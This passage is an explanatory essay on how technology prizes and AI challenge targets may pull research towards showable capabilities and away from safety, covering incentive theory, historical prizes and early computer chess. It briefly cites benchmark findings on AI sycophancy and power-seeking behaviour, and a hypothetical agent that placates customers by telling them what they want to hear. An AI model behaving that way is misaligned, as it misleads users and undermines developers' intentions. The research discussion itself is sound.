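# How prizes and grand challenges steer AI research between capabilities and safety

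## Prizes, challenge targets and the claim that they favour what is easy to show

A technology prize is a sum of money that a government, company or charity offers for a technical result. A common early example is the Longitude Prize, which the British government set up in 1714 for a way of finding a ship's east–west position at sea. Patents and research grants displaced prizes in the early twentieth century, but prizes came back into favour in the 1990s. AI prizes date from 1980, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered money for the first program to beat the world chess champion. Later sponsors have offered prizes for driverless cars, convincing conversation, visual puzzles and mathematics. Some people suspect that these contests pull research towards feats that look good in public and away from the slower work of making AI systems dependable and safe.

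An *inducement prize* is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever meets a stated goal. A *recognition prize*, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards work already done. *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), the record of a workshop at the US National Academies, makes the same distinction, and *Innovation inducement prizes*, a research review by the economist Heidi Williams, calls the two kinds "targeted" and "blue-sky". Inducement prizes could steer researchers most directly, because competitors know beforehand what will count as success. A *challenge target* is a feat that a field or a company publicly sets out to achieve, such as beating the best human players at Go. It can steer research in the same way without prize money.

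Much AI research also relies on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test problems on which researchers score and compare systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a community agrees on the data and on a single number to summarise performance, and that a public leaderboard then encourages people to compete on it. Organisers who fear that entrants will prepare for the particular questions keep some of them secret as a *hidden test*. A sponsor can turn a benchmark into an inducement prize just by offering a sum of money for reaching a given score.

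The terms capability, reliability and alignment describe different qualities of an AI system. For an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) that handles airline refunds, *capability* is what it can do at its best, such as untangling a booking with four connections and a missed flight. Its *reliability* is how rarely it fails across everything customers send, including badly worded requests, and on days when the database is slow. Its *alignment* is whether it pursues what its developers and users intend rather than a related goal, such as closing complaints quickly by telling people what they want to hear. *Safety work* is research on reliability and alignment and on finding or preventing harmful behaviour.

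Capability is often *legible*, meaning that outsiders can easily see and judge it. Anyone can tell who won a chess match, for example, but watching a system for an afternoon won't show that it fails once in a million uses.

### Three claims in one

The suspicion about prizes bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

One assumption behind this claim is that prizes move effort at all. If a company would have built the same system in the same year anyway, the prize deserves neither blame nor credit for it. *Additionality* is the economists' term for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the prize. Evidence on it is thin. Even *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a literature review by Challenge Works, an organisation whose business is running prizes, concedes that only a few studies have tested for additionality with a convincing comparison.

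Another claim is that prizes direct effort towards whatever a judge can assess in a single demonstration. The evidence on this is in the contest rules, which show what the sponsor paid for, how the judges checked it, and which qualities of the winning system were left out.

The remaining claim, which matters most for AI safety, is that the effort contests attract is taken from safety work. This does not follow from the other two. A contest might bring in students and hobbyists who would otherwise have been writing video games, so that capability work gains people and safety work loses none. It might also reward a showy safety result, such as breaking a system's defences in front of an audience. Testing the claim requires finding out where the contestants came from and what they stopped doing.

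### Why economists recommend prizes

The standard argument for prizes is that they suit a funder that knows what it wants but not the best route to it or the best team. With a grant or a contract, the funder has to choose the researchers and approve their method before seeing any results. With a prize, it states the goal and the sum, people who think they can reach the goal come forward, and the funder pays only if someone succeeds.

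In *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), Brian Wright formally compared patents, prizes and research contracts according to what the funder and the researchers each know. A patent lets the inventor charge a monopoly price, so some people go without a product even though they would pay more than it costs to make (deadweight loss). As Williams summarises his results, a prize or contract beats a patent if both sides know the invention's cost and value, because the funder can then pay for it directly and avoid most of that loss. If the researchers know more than the funder, and the funder has to fix the reward before learning more, a patent may do better, since firms will drop projects they privately know to be worthless. Challenge Works reads Wright as favouring prizes for problems that are hard but not wildly speculative, where capable researchers are scarce or unknown, and contracts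 for predictable work. Wright also saw a drawback in racing, because rival teams duplicate each other's work, hide their intermediate findings, and can together spend more than the solution is worth.

A funder who does not know how to achieve a result therefore has a reason to offer a prize, but one who does not know what the result is worth has a reason not to. Many AI challenge targets involve both kinds of ignorance. The sponsor of a chess prize, for example, can define victory exactly but has very little idea what it is worth to anyone.

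Another argument for prizes is that they reward effort the funder cannot see. Rietzke (2015), in *Push or Pull?*, separates "push" funding, which pays for the inputs to research, from "pull" funding, which pays for its output. A funder can check that a team bought the laboratory equipment it promised, but not how hard the team thought. Because a prize pays only on success, it gives the team a reason to make that hidden effort. Rietzke's own result is that a grant can still be the better choice, so long as the problem of hidden effort is not too severe. When the funder does not know how able the researchers are, a prize gives the abler ones more than they needed to take part. A grant conditional on an agreed investment wastes less, and since good equipment makes effort more productive, it can even encourage some of the effort that nobody monitors.

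Prizes also need a goal that somebody can write down. Williams reports that economists widely agree prizes suit basic research badly, because the most valuable discoveries are often ones no sponsor would have thought to ask for. Sponsors of an alignment prize face a similar problem, since researchers do not agree on what a finished solution would look like.

### What the rules leave out

In Rietzke's model, a project either succeeds or fails and everyone can see which, but actual inventions succeed in some respects and fail in others. Williams's example of a "demonstration project" is the Ansari X Prize, which went in 2004 to the first private team to build a spacecraft able to carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres and fly it twice within two weeks. The winners had to prove that this was possible, but not that anyone would buy a ticket or how often such a craft would crash in a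 thousand flights.

Galasso, Mitchell and Virág (2018), in *A theory of grand innovation prizes*, model inventions as having many dimensions, only some of which a sponsor can specify and measure in advance. The rules can include height, speed or a test score, but mostly cannot include ease of manufacture, appeal to users or long-run effects. If the winner takes the cash and the invention passes to the public, a team that wants the money will meet the target and neglect everything else, because nothing else affects what it gets paid. Patents without prizes also have faults. The inventor captures only part of the social value of an improvement and so does too little even on the measurable dimensions, and a race to patent favours speed over quality.

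Their remedy is for the sponsor to pay cash for the measurable target and let the winner keep the patent, so that the winner also profits from the product. Since that profit depends on whether people want the product, the team has a reason to work on qualities that the rules never mentioned. Most sponsors of large prizes already let winners keep their patents, which older theory had trouble explaining because it treated prizes as a replacement for patents. Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, arrive at a related design for cases where the funder also needs someone to carry out the innovation. This design relies mainly on favouring the innovator for the follow-on contract, and adds a cash prize only when the innovation is valuable enough.

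In 1992 a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator that met their technical specification. Whirlpool won in 1993, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. The refrigerator was expensive, sales fell short, and, according to Williams, Whirlpool never collected the prize. If the prize had depended only on the specification, the utilities would have paid in full for a refrigerator that few people wanted. An *advance market commitment* goes further in tying payment to the market. The sponsor promises to buy a set quantity of a future product at a set price if it meets a standard. Governments and the Gates Foundation launched one in 2009, worth $1.5 billion, for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, and poor countries also had to ask for the vaccine before the sponsors paid.

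All these arrangements protect a neglected quality only as far as customers notice it and will pay for it, so they probably work better for reliability than for alignment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic asked more than 80,000 people around the world about AI, they named unreliability more often than any other concern. Customers have much more trouble telling a system that shares its user's aims from one that merely behaves well in ordinary use, and they have little reason to pay extra to prevent harms to strangers. Letting the winner profit from the product might therefore encourage everyday reliability but do almost nothing for alignment. If a feat has no product behind it, such as a win at a board game, there may be no market to reward the qualities the prize neglects.

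### A worked example

Economists who study pay have long asked whether a prize for one kind of work hurts another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, opened with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill whatever the test covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the answer depends on whether doing more of one task makes the other harder or easier for the teacher.

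The following illustration is in the manner of their model, with invented numbers. A team chooses an amount *m* of measured work, which the prize rules score, and an amount *r* of unmeasured work, which they do not. Its costs are

(*m*² + *r*²)/2 + *k·m·r*.

Each kind of work gets dearer the more of it the team does. The number *k* says how the two interact. If *k* is positive they compete, as when both need the same few engineers. If *k* is zero they are independent. If *k* is negative each makes the other cheaper, as when tools for finding bugs also raise the score. The market pays *s* = 0.4 for a unit of either, and a prize adds *p* for each unit of *m*. The team increases each kind of work until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

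*m* + *k·r* = *s* + *p*  and  *r* + *k·m* = *s*.

Solving the pair gives

*m* = (*s* + *p* − *k·s*)/(1 − *k*²)  and  *r* = (*s* − *k*(*s* + *p*))/(1 − *k*²).

Raising the prize from 0 to 0.2 then has these effects:

| | *m* without prize | *m* with prize | *r* without prize | *r* with prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 (they compete) | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| *k* = 0 (independent) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
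| *k* = −0.5 (they help each other) | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The prize always increases measured work. The second condition, which rearranges to *r* = *s* − *k·m*, gives the effect on unmeasured work. For each unit the prize adds to *m*, the team does *k* units less of *r*, or more if *k* is negative. When the two kinds of work compete, a large enough prize eliminates unmeasured work, which in this example happens at *p* = 0.4.

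The same equations reproduce the neglect that Galasso and colleagues describe. If the market pays nothing, as when the winner has to give the invention away, the team does no unmeasured work when *k* is 0 or 0.5, however large the prize. It does some only if *k* is negative, because unmeasured work then helps it to win.

If the market still pays 0.4 for *m* but only 0.1 for *r*, and the two compete with *k* = 0.5, the team does no unmeasured work even before anyone offers a prize. A prize therefore cannot displace safety work in such a field, because the market has already left none.

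The model simplifies real contests, which tend to pay a lump sum to one winner, so *p* has to stand for how much each extra bit of measured work adds to a team's expected winnings. It also leaves out the newcomers whom a prize attracts from elsewhere. And *k* partly depends on how people organise the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if a school had different teachers for basic skills and higher-order thinking, paying for test scores would do less damage. Similarly, a laboratory with a separate safety team should have a *k* closer to zero than a six-person start-up where everyone works towards the same demonstration, although the laboratory's teams may still compete for computing time.

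Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strongly to reward the measurable task when nobody can reward the other. In the notation above, and with perfect measurement, the best rate is the value of a unit of *m* minus *k* times the value of a unit of *r*, so long as some of both gets done. If *k* is large and the unmeasured work is valuable enough, the best rate falls to zero or below. They prove an extreme case for a home-repair contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose workmanship, which matters greatly, cannot. If attention to one comes entirely at the expense of the other, the homeowner should pay a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time. The proof assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus, which is plausible for scientists. Where researchers would have done a fair amount of safety work out of interest, a large prize for something else could be worse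 than no prize.

### Do capability and safety work compete?

Theory alone does not settle the question, because the sign of *k* has to be determined for each case. The available evidence on AI is indirect, since it comes from comparing models with one another.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 26 chat models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades how well answers suit human preferences and which developers treat as a measure of alignment. The capability tests correlated with one another at only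 67.5% on average, so by this standard those two safety benchmarks mostly measure capability.

More capable models did worse on some other safety benchmarks. The correlation between capability and score was −66.8% for a test of sycophancy (a model's tendency to repeat the answer that the user seems to want) and −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, which uses text adventure games to measure harmful and power-seeking behaviour. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that as models become more capable, they get better at knowing what is right but not more disposed to do it, though they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring. Capability can also create the hazard. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* says that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can give help with weapon design that GPT-2 was too weak to give.

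None of these correlations is *k*. A company with more money may do more of both kinds of work, and its models will then score well on both even if the two compete for staff. Changes over time are a little more informative, and Rabanser and colleagues measured them for reliability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks for agents, one of general research tasks and one of customer service, and ran each task five times. Part of their reliability score is consistency. A model that succeeds on a fraction *q* of its attempts at a task scores (2*q* − 1)² for consistency on that task. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, while overall reliability rose only slightly, and barely at all on the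 research tasks.

Progress was uneven across the qualities that make up the average. Recent models were noticeably better at judging their own chances of success, and they broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task and vary more in which they choose. Rabanser and colleagues read the uneven progress as a sign that developers deliberately trained for the qualities that improved. Even the small overall gain may be overstated. A third of the overall score is the Brier score, which compares stated confidence with results, and Ren and colleagues had found that it tracks accuracy almost perfectly (95.5%) across language models answering exam questions. If the same holds for agents, some of the measured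 gain in reliability reflects higher accuracy.

So gains in capability seem to improve some safety properties, worsen others, and leave consistency about the same. Direct work on safety does better. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, describes capability and safety as only partly correlated, and reports that extra training for safe behaviour reduced models' vulnerability by more than growth in general capability would predict. This is encouraging for safety work, but it also strengthens the worry about prizes. If safety improved automatically with capability, it would not matter much which of the two a contest drew people into. Where safety needs people working on it directly, a prize that draws them away sets it back, by an amount that depends on who entered and what work they set aside to do so.

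## What older technology prizes achieved

Historians have had time to find out who entered the older technology prizes and what became of the winning inventions. Three of these contests paid for different things. Britain's longitude prize paid for accuracy on a trial voyage, the Kremer prizes for human-powered flight each paid for a single feat, and the American refrigerator contest paid mostly for refrigerators sold.

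### Longitude

Sailors in 1714 could work out their latitude from the height of the sun or a star, but they had no dependable way of finding their longitude. In principle, they could find it with a clock. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if the sun is at its highest when a clock set to London time reads three in the afternoon, the ship is 45 degrees west of London. The hard part was building a clock that kept time for weeks on a rolling ship, since every four minutes of error shifted the calculated longitude by a degree.

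Under the Longitude Act, Parliament offered £10,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea to within one degree (60 nautical miles at the equator), £15,000 for two thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree, according to *Inventing Prizes* (Khan, 2015), a historical survey of innovation awards. Twenty-two commissioners, including the astronomer royal and the Speaker of the House of Commons, would judge the entries. For a clock, half a degree meant an error of no more than two minutes, or about three seconds a day on a six-week crossing. The method also had to prove "practicable and useful at sea" on a voyage to the West Indies, but the Act did not define "useful".

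John Harrison, a clockmaker with little schooling, spent decades on the longitude problem and finished a large watch in 1759. His son William took it to Jamaica in the winter of 1761–62 and found it about five seconds slow after 81 days. The commissioners would not accept the result, partly because nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to check it. In 1764 William took the watch to Barbados, and after 47 days it was 39 seconds out. This was an error of about ten nautical miles, a third of what the top prize allowed.

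The commissioners still suspected that Harrison's watch might be a fluke, or that only he could make one so good. A new Act in 1765 let him have half the reward for explaining the mechanism and withheld the other half until other makers had produced watches that worked as well. Harrison saw this as a change of terms after he had won, and he was right on the wording, since the 1714 Act did not mention copies. But a navy with hundreds of ships had little use for a watch that only one man in his seventies could build. The watchmaker Larcum Kendall finished a copy in 1769, and James Cook took it on his second Pacific voyage and came to trust it. The copy cost about £500, far too much for an ordinary ship. The commissioners never paid Harrison the rest of the reward. Parliament voted him £8,750 in 1773, after George III took his side, which is why specialists say that nobody officially won the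 prize.

The Barbados voyage showed what one watch could do. The sponsors asked only after the trial whether the design was reliable, so that other watches built to it would do as well. The question was sensible, but raising it so late led to eight years of quarrelling and made them look like cheats.

### Human-powered flight

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered a prize for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a mile-long figure of eight. The American engineer Paul MacCready won it eighteen years later. *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?* (Davis and Davis, 2004) reports that he had shown no interest in the prize until 1976, when he owed $100,000 because a relative's business had failed. He noticed that the prize, by then £50,000, was worth about the same. Few prizes have such clear evidence that they prompted work the winner would not otherwise have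 done.

MacCready saw that his aircraft only had to fly the course once, so it did not need the margin of structural safety that even a hang glider has. He could therefore build a 70-pound machine with a 30-metre wingspan from aluminium tubing, piano wire, plastic film and tape. It won in 1977. Durability was unmeasured work in the earlier model's sense, and he won in large part by leaving it out. Two years later, a version that needed about a third less power crossed the English Channel in 2 hours and 49 minutes, winning a second Kremer prize of £100,000.

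Kremer and the Royal Aeronautical Society later offered prizes for speed and for smaller, more practical craft, hoping to widen the sport's appeal, but no industry followed. Davis and Davis do find other benefits. MacCready's team had learned to do a lot with very little power, and they applied this to solar aircraft, high-altitude aircraft for NASA, and an electric car developed with General Motors and shown in 1990. These benefits came through the later career of one gifted engineer, and no sponsor could have written them into the prize rules.

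### Refrigerators

The American refrigerator contest came closest to paying for use. A consortium of 24 utilities sponsored it, and only firms that had made at least 100,000 refrigerators a year for four years could enter. Fourteen firms bid and two built prototypes. Whirlpool won with a refrigerator that refined its existing technology, used about 30% less energy than federal rules allowed, and contained no CFCs, the coolants that damage the ozone layer. The consortium would pay Whirlpool for each refrigerator sold in its members' territories. The $30 million purse came to $120 per refrigerator at the target of 250,000 units. To prove its sales, Whirlpool charged shops slightly more and refunded the difference when they reported who had bought each refrigerator.

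Sales fell 30–35% short of the target, and Whirlpool stopped making the model before the 1997 deadline. Energy prices had fallen, buyers would not pay extra for efficiency, and the manufacturers' trade association had persuaded the government to delay stricter standards from 1998 to 2001. The contest rules had also kept Whirlpool from advertising the model nationally, because the utilities were paying only for their own areas. Davis and Davis describe a payment per refrigerator, which would have given Whirlpool roughly two thirds of the purse, but Williams says it got nothing. Davis and Davis also cite an estimate that the programme cost $26.3 million in total, which is hard to reconcile with Whirlpool receiving nothing.

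Whirlpool's winning refrigerator disappeared, but General Electric, Amana and Frigidaire all began making very efficient, CFC-free models after Whirlpool won. Whirlpool's own programme manager thought ordinary customer rebates would have worked better, because they need no elaborate tracking and do not leave one firm with all the risk.

When a prize pays for use, the reward depends on energy prices and regulation, which the inventor cannot control, and takes years to determine. The Kremer judges could decide whether an aircraft had won after a few minutes of flying, but they learned almost nothing about whether it was good for anything else.

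In 2006 Netflix launched a machine-learning contest, offering $1 million for an algorithm that improved predictions of customers' film ratings by a set margin. Khan reports that the contest drew some 27,000 entrants and paid out in 2009, but Netflix later decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work needed to deploy the winning code.

### The money that prizes draw in

The 26 teams that competed for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight spent more than $100 million. Challenge Works cites a similar ratio for a later contest to build rocket-powered lunar landers, where a $2 million purse drew about $20 million in spending. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found ratios of spending to prize money from 2 to 50. They guess that the ratio is between 2 and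 10 for an average prize of $100,000 or more. They had not checked the figures and suspected that researchers rarely study prizes that failed.

These ratios are a weaker measure of how much spending the prizes caused than they seem, because some teams would have spent the money anyway. According to Challenge Works, the researcher Luciano Kay studied the two space contests and concluded that the Ansari prize sped up work already under way, while the lunar lander prize started work in a niche where nobody had been active. Heavy spending also does not guarantee a usable product. The Ansari winners soon had a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic for a passenger version of their spacecraft. That version broke up on a test flight in 2014, killing one of the pilots, and did not take paying customers to the edge of space until 2023.

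The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for clean cars that exceeded the equivalent of 100 miles per gallon and could be manufactured commercially. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) studied the competition by observing events and by interviewing and surveying participants. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Entrants included high-school students, racing enthusiasts and start-ups. Many told the researchers that winning was not a significant motive and that they had entered for publicity, the chance of new markets, or fun. Murray said that economists who hear of a hundred teams chasing one prize are "horrified" by the duplication, but she thought it reasonable when nobody knows what the solution should look like.

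The organisers began with one class of vehicle and one race, but had to change to two divisions and add two more races while the contest was running. Murray and colleagues identify three ways real prizes depart from theory: specifications are hard to write, motives vary, and contests take work to govern. *Governing innovation prizes* (2014), an essay on the same contest, criticises economists for all but assuming that sponsors can be trusted to pay. Harrison's difficulty in collecting the longitude prize is evidence against that assumption.

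### Farm machinery and the value of a medal

The best statistical evidence on inducement prizes comes from Victorian farm machinery. From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held an annual show, and a year ahead it announced which machines it wanted improved and what money and medals it would give. Its engineers tested reapers at harvest time on working farms and drove traction engines over a deliberately rough course. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for sheaf-binding machines because none worked well enough, and a year later they gave it to an improved one. These trials covered much more of what buyers cared about than the Kremer rules did. They were also expensive, a major reason the society later held fewer of them.

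Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, matched 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions between 1839 and 1939 with British patent records. They sorted the data into twelve types of machinery and asked whether entries and patents for a type rose when the society offered more prizes for it, after allowing for each type's own trend and for conditions that affected all types in a given year. Between 1856 and 1872 the society rotated its prizes on a fixed three-year cycle, so in those years it could not have timed them to favour types that were already improving fast.

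Prizes attracted entrants. Doubling the total prize money raised entries by 7%, and each extra medal raised them by 12%. Doubling the number of cash awards while keeping their average size constant raised entries by 23% (Challenge Works gives 33%, from the 2012 journal version), but making the awards bigger did not raise entries.

The effect on patents is less certain. In the rotation years, an extra medal went with 8% more patents, and with 18% more patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew, a sign that they thought them valuable. Doubling the cash added less than 1% to patents. Over the whole century, and over 1853–1880, Brunt and colleagues found no effect distinguishable from zero. This is odd because if the society had favoured fast-moving types in other years, that bias should have made prizes look more effective in those years. Perhaps prizes mattered less as news began to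 travel by other routes, or perhaps inventors who knew when their turn would come held back inventions for the right year, which Brunt and colleagues concede would exaggerate the effect in the rotation years.

They also tested whether prizes only moved inventors from one type of machinery to another. Of 705 people who entered during the rotation years, 454 entered more than once and 95 switched to another type of machinery, but a prize did not significantly raise the odds of switching. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the contests, perhaps because they learned from the prize list what farmers needed. This is the best evidence available against the idea that prizes draw effort away from neighbouring fields. It does not show whether prizes lead people to neglect unmeasured work within a single project.

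Cash can hardly have been the attraction, since the typical award was worth about a third of the price of a single machine. (Kudymowa and colleagues misread this figure as a third of the development cost.) A manufacturer could advertise a medal as a seal of quality for years, and it was worth most to someone with a product to sell. Most of the six studies that Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed on the question found prestige a stronger incentive than money, and the size of a purse had little to do with how much publicity a prize received. MacCready was an exception, since he came for the money. Prestige also costs money to create. James English, who has written a history of cultural prizes, estimated that a $50,000 award might cost $500,000 a year to run once the sponsor has paid for publicity and administration. But if reputation matters more than money, a famous challenge target with no purse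 could steer researchers as strongly as a rich prize.

### Whole fields of science

Recognition prizes also seem to draw researchers to the topics they reward. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) linked 405 scientific prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published. It matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate on six measures, including papers, citations and newcomers, in the ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the winning topics had 40% more papers than their matches, 33% more citations, 37% more new entrants and 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists. Citations grew about 2% more when the prize came with money.

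Jin and colleagues call the relationship non-causal. Prize committees try to pick topics that are about to matter, and matching topics on ten years of growth does not rule out that they sometimes succeed. Funding does not seem to explain the relationship, at least among topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, where grants stayed level after the prize.

Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time, so more than half had published before. If some of them left the matched topics, the gap between the two groups would overstate the total gain. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart that found a similar loss in citations. Researchers working close to a prizewinner's subject were cited less than before, except in fields that had been poorly cited to begin with. A prize for an AI capability could similarly draw attention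 away from the safety questions nearest to it.

Sigurdson's 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Kudymowa and colleagues summarise, studied a modern inducement prize, the US military's 2005 race for driverless cars. It compared participants with similar scientists who had not taken part, more than 1,600 people in all. Over the next ten years, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors a year and published more often with people from other disciplines. This is a lasting effect on careers, but it does not show that the research got better or what other work it displaced.

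### Do the famous stories mislead?

Advocates often oversimplify the history of prizes. Boys climbed chimneys until Parliament passed an effective ban in 1875, but *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* (2026) credits extendable brushes, which won a Royal Society of Arts prize in 1802, with ending child chimney sweeping. The guide also attributes transatlantic flight to a *Daily Mail* prize of 1919. Davis and Davis point out that the Wright brothers flew before the major prizes for powered flight existed, then stayed out of contests for years for fear that rivals would copy them. Wartime contracts and government subsidies did far more than prizes to create the airlines.

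Khan makes this objection systematically. Inventors had been working on longitude for more than a century before Britain offered its prize in 1714, and Spain, Venice and Holland had offered large sums and given up. A solution would have been lucrative even without the prize, so the prize may not have caused it. Some sponsors also failed to pay, which makes inventors less willing to trust the next one. Nicolas Leblanc found the process for making soda from salt that the French Academy of Sciences had asked for in 1775, and Philippe de Girard built the flax-spinning machine for which Napoleon had offered a million francs, but neither received his reward. Judges also favoured people of standing. Sir Humphry Davy received £2,000 for his miners' safety lamp, while George Stephenson, a self-taught engineer who had solved the same problem, got 100 guineas. In Khan's sample of eminent British inventors,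 an elite education doubled the chance of winning a prize.

Khan concludes that prizes lost favour in the nineteenth century for good reasons, and that patents did better because they let buyers decide what an invention was worth. The Royal Society of Arts for a long time refused prizes to anyone who took out a patent, so inventors with something valuable went elsewhere and the society rewarded minor improvements. Khan also counts unclaimed prizes as failures. This is less persuasive, since a sponsor loses little when nobody wins, unless the money sits idle. A French prize of 100,000 francs for a cholera cure sat largely unspent well into the twentieth century.

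Challenge Works defends prizes by arguing that hardly anyone now proposes them as a replacement for patents. Winners usually keep their patents, so the trouble at the Royal Society of Arts should not recur. It attributes many failures to poor design and administration, and argues that a contest can leave behind useful networks and public interest even when nobody meets the goal. The point about patents answers part of Khan's case well. The claim about networks is hard to test, and could be used to defend almost any failed prize. Neither addresses her complaint about judges, and the automotive contest suggests that running a prize fairly is still difficult. Khan accepts, in a 2020 book that Kudymowa and colleagues cite, that prizes can help where markets fail or a neglected problem needs attention.

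Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study, the one on farm machinery, that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on the amount of innovation. Challenge Works attributes the shortage to sponsors tailoring each prize to its problem, which makes prizes hard to compare. In 2012 Williams suggested that American federal agencies run field experiments on prizes. As of 2026, Challenge Works' main evidence that prizes create new work, rather than just redirect existing work, still comes from a Victorian agricultural society.

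## Chess and the Fredkin Prize

Computer scientists had been working on chess for three decades before Edward Fredkin offered money for a program that could beat the world champion. That history helps show how much a prize adds. Critics of competitive computer chess include John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who came to think it had damaged the science it was supposed to serve.

### Why researchers chose chess

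In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) conceded that a chess program might have no practical use, but hoped that writing one would help with harder problems such as translation, telephone routing and logical deduction. Chess seemed a good place to start because its rules define the legal moves and the goal exactly, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Most people also thought that playing it well required thinking, so a good chess program would force them either to admit that a machine could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

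Other games had clear rules too, and researchers tried checkers, Nim and Go. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of computer chess, Ensmenger (2011) argues that researchers favored chess because of the culture around it. Western intellectuals admired the game, and many early programmers played it. Players had a standard notation and a large library of recorded games, which programmers could use as test data. The Elo rating system, which the US Chess Federation had adopted by the 1960s, estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players. Chess programmers could therefore show measurable progress every year, while researchers working on language or deduction had nothing comparable.

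Chess matches also had dramatic appeal. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the weakness of chess programs. AI researchers then arranged for him to play one, and it beat him. His opponents used the result against him for years, although his criticism of AI never depended on his skill at chess.

In the same year the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended the expensive computer time he spent on chess by calling the game the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is small, cheap and quick to reproduce. Physicists complained about the computer time, and he eventually lost the directorship of his institute. Both sides of the later argument used his fruit fly comparison.

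### Two ways to choose a move

In principle, a program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, but Shannon showed that this is impractical. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A real program therefore has to stop searching early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's rough formula counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, made small adjustments for features such as weak pawns, and subtracted Black's total from White's.

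Shannon described two ways of using such a score. A *type A* program examines every move, every reply to it, and so on to a fixed depth. A *type B* program examines only the moves that look promising and follows those further. It stops only where the position is quiet, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of queens is meaningless. Type B is closer to how people play. In an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master choosing a move considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in all. Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant examining about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes a move even at an optimistic one position per microsecond.

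Both types pick a move by *minimax*, which assumes that each side will make its best move. Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The table gives scores for the resulting positions, with high numbers good for White. The lowest score in each row comes from Shannon's example, and the others are invented.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
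|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +5 | −7 |
| C | −6 | 0 | +8 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth +1 to White, B is worth −7 and C is worth −6. White plays A, even though C would score +8 if Black blundered. In a deeper search, the program works back from the final positions in the same way, taking the lowest score at Black's turns and the highest at White's.

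*Alpha-beta pruning*, which several researchers including McCarthy seem to have invented independently in the 1950s, gets the same answer with less work. Examining all the replies to A establishes that White can get at least +1. The program then scores the first reply to B and finds −7. Black can choose that reply, so B cannot be better than −7 for White, and the program can skip the other two. The same happens with C, so the program scores five positions instead of nine. The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the replies. If the −7 had come last, the program would have had to score every reply to B.

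With *b* possible moves at each turn, a search *d* turns deep covers *b^d* positions without pruning. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about 2*b*^(*d*/2) if the search always tries the best moves first. For 30 moves and six turns, that is about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million. Unlike type B selection, alpha-beta never discards a move that could have changed the result.

These formulas explain why type A programs improved so steadily. With ideal pruning, looking one turn further ahead takes about 5.5 times as much computing on average. Computers were getting faster by a roughly constant factor every few years, so programs kept searching deeper without new ideas about chess. Ensmenger adds that minimax programs were easy to write and hard to break, so hobbyists could tinker with the scoring formula without changing the rest. One remaining weakness was the *horizon effect*, in which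 a program that looks eight turns ahead misses a disaster on the ninth.

### How tournaments settled the method

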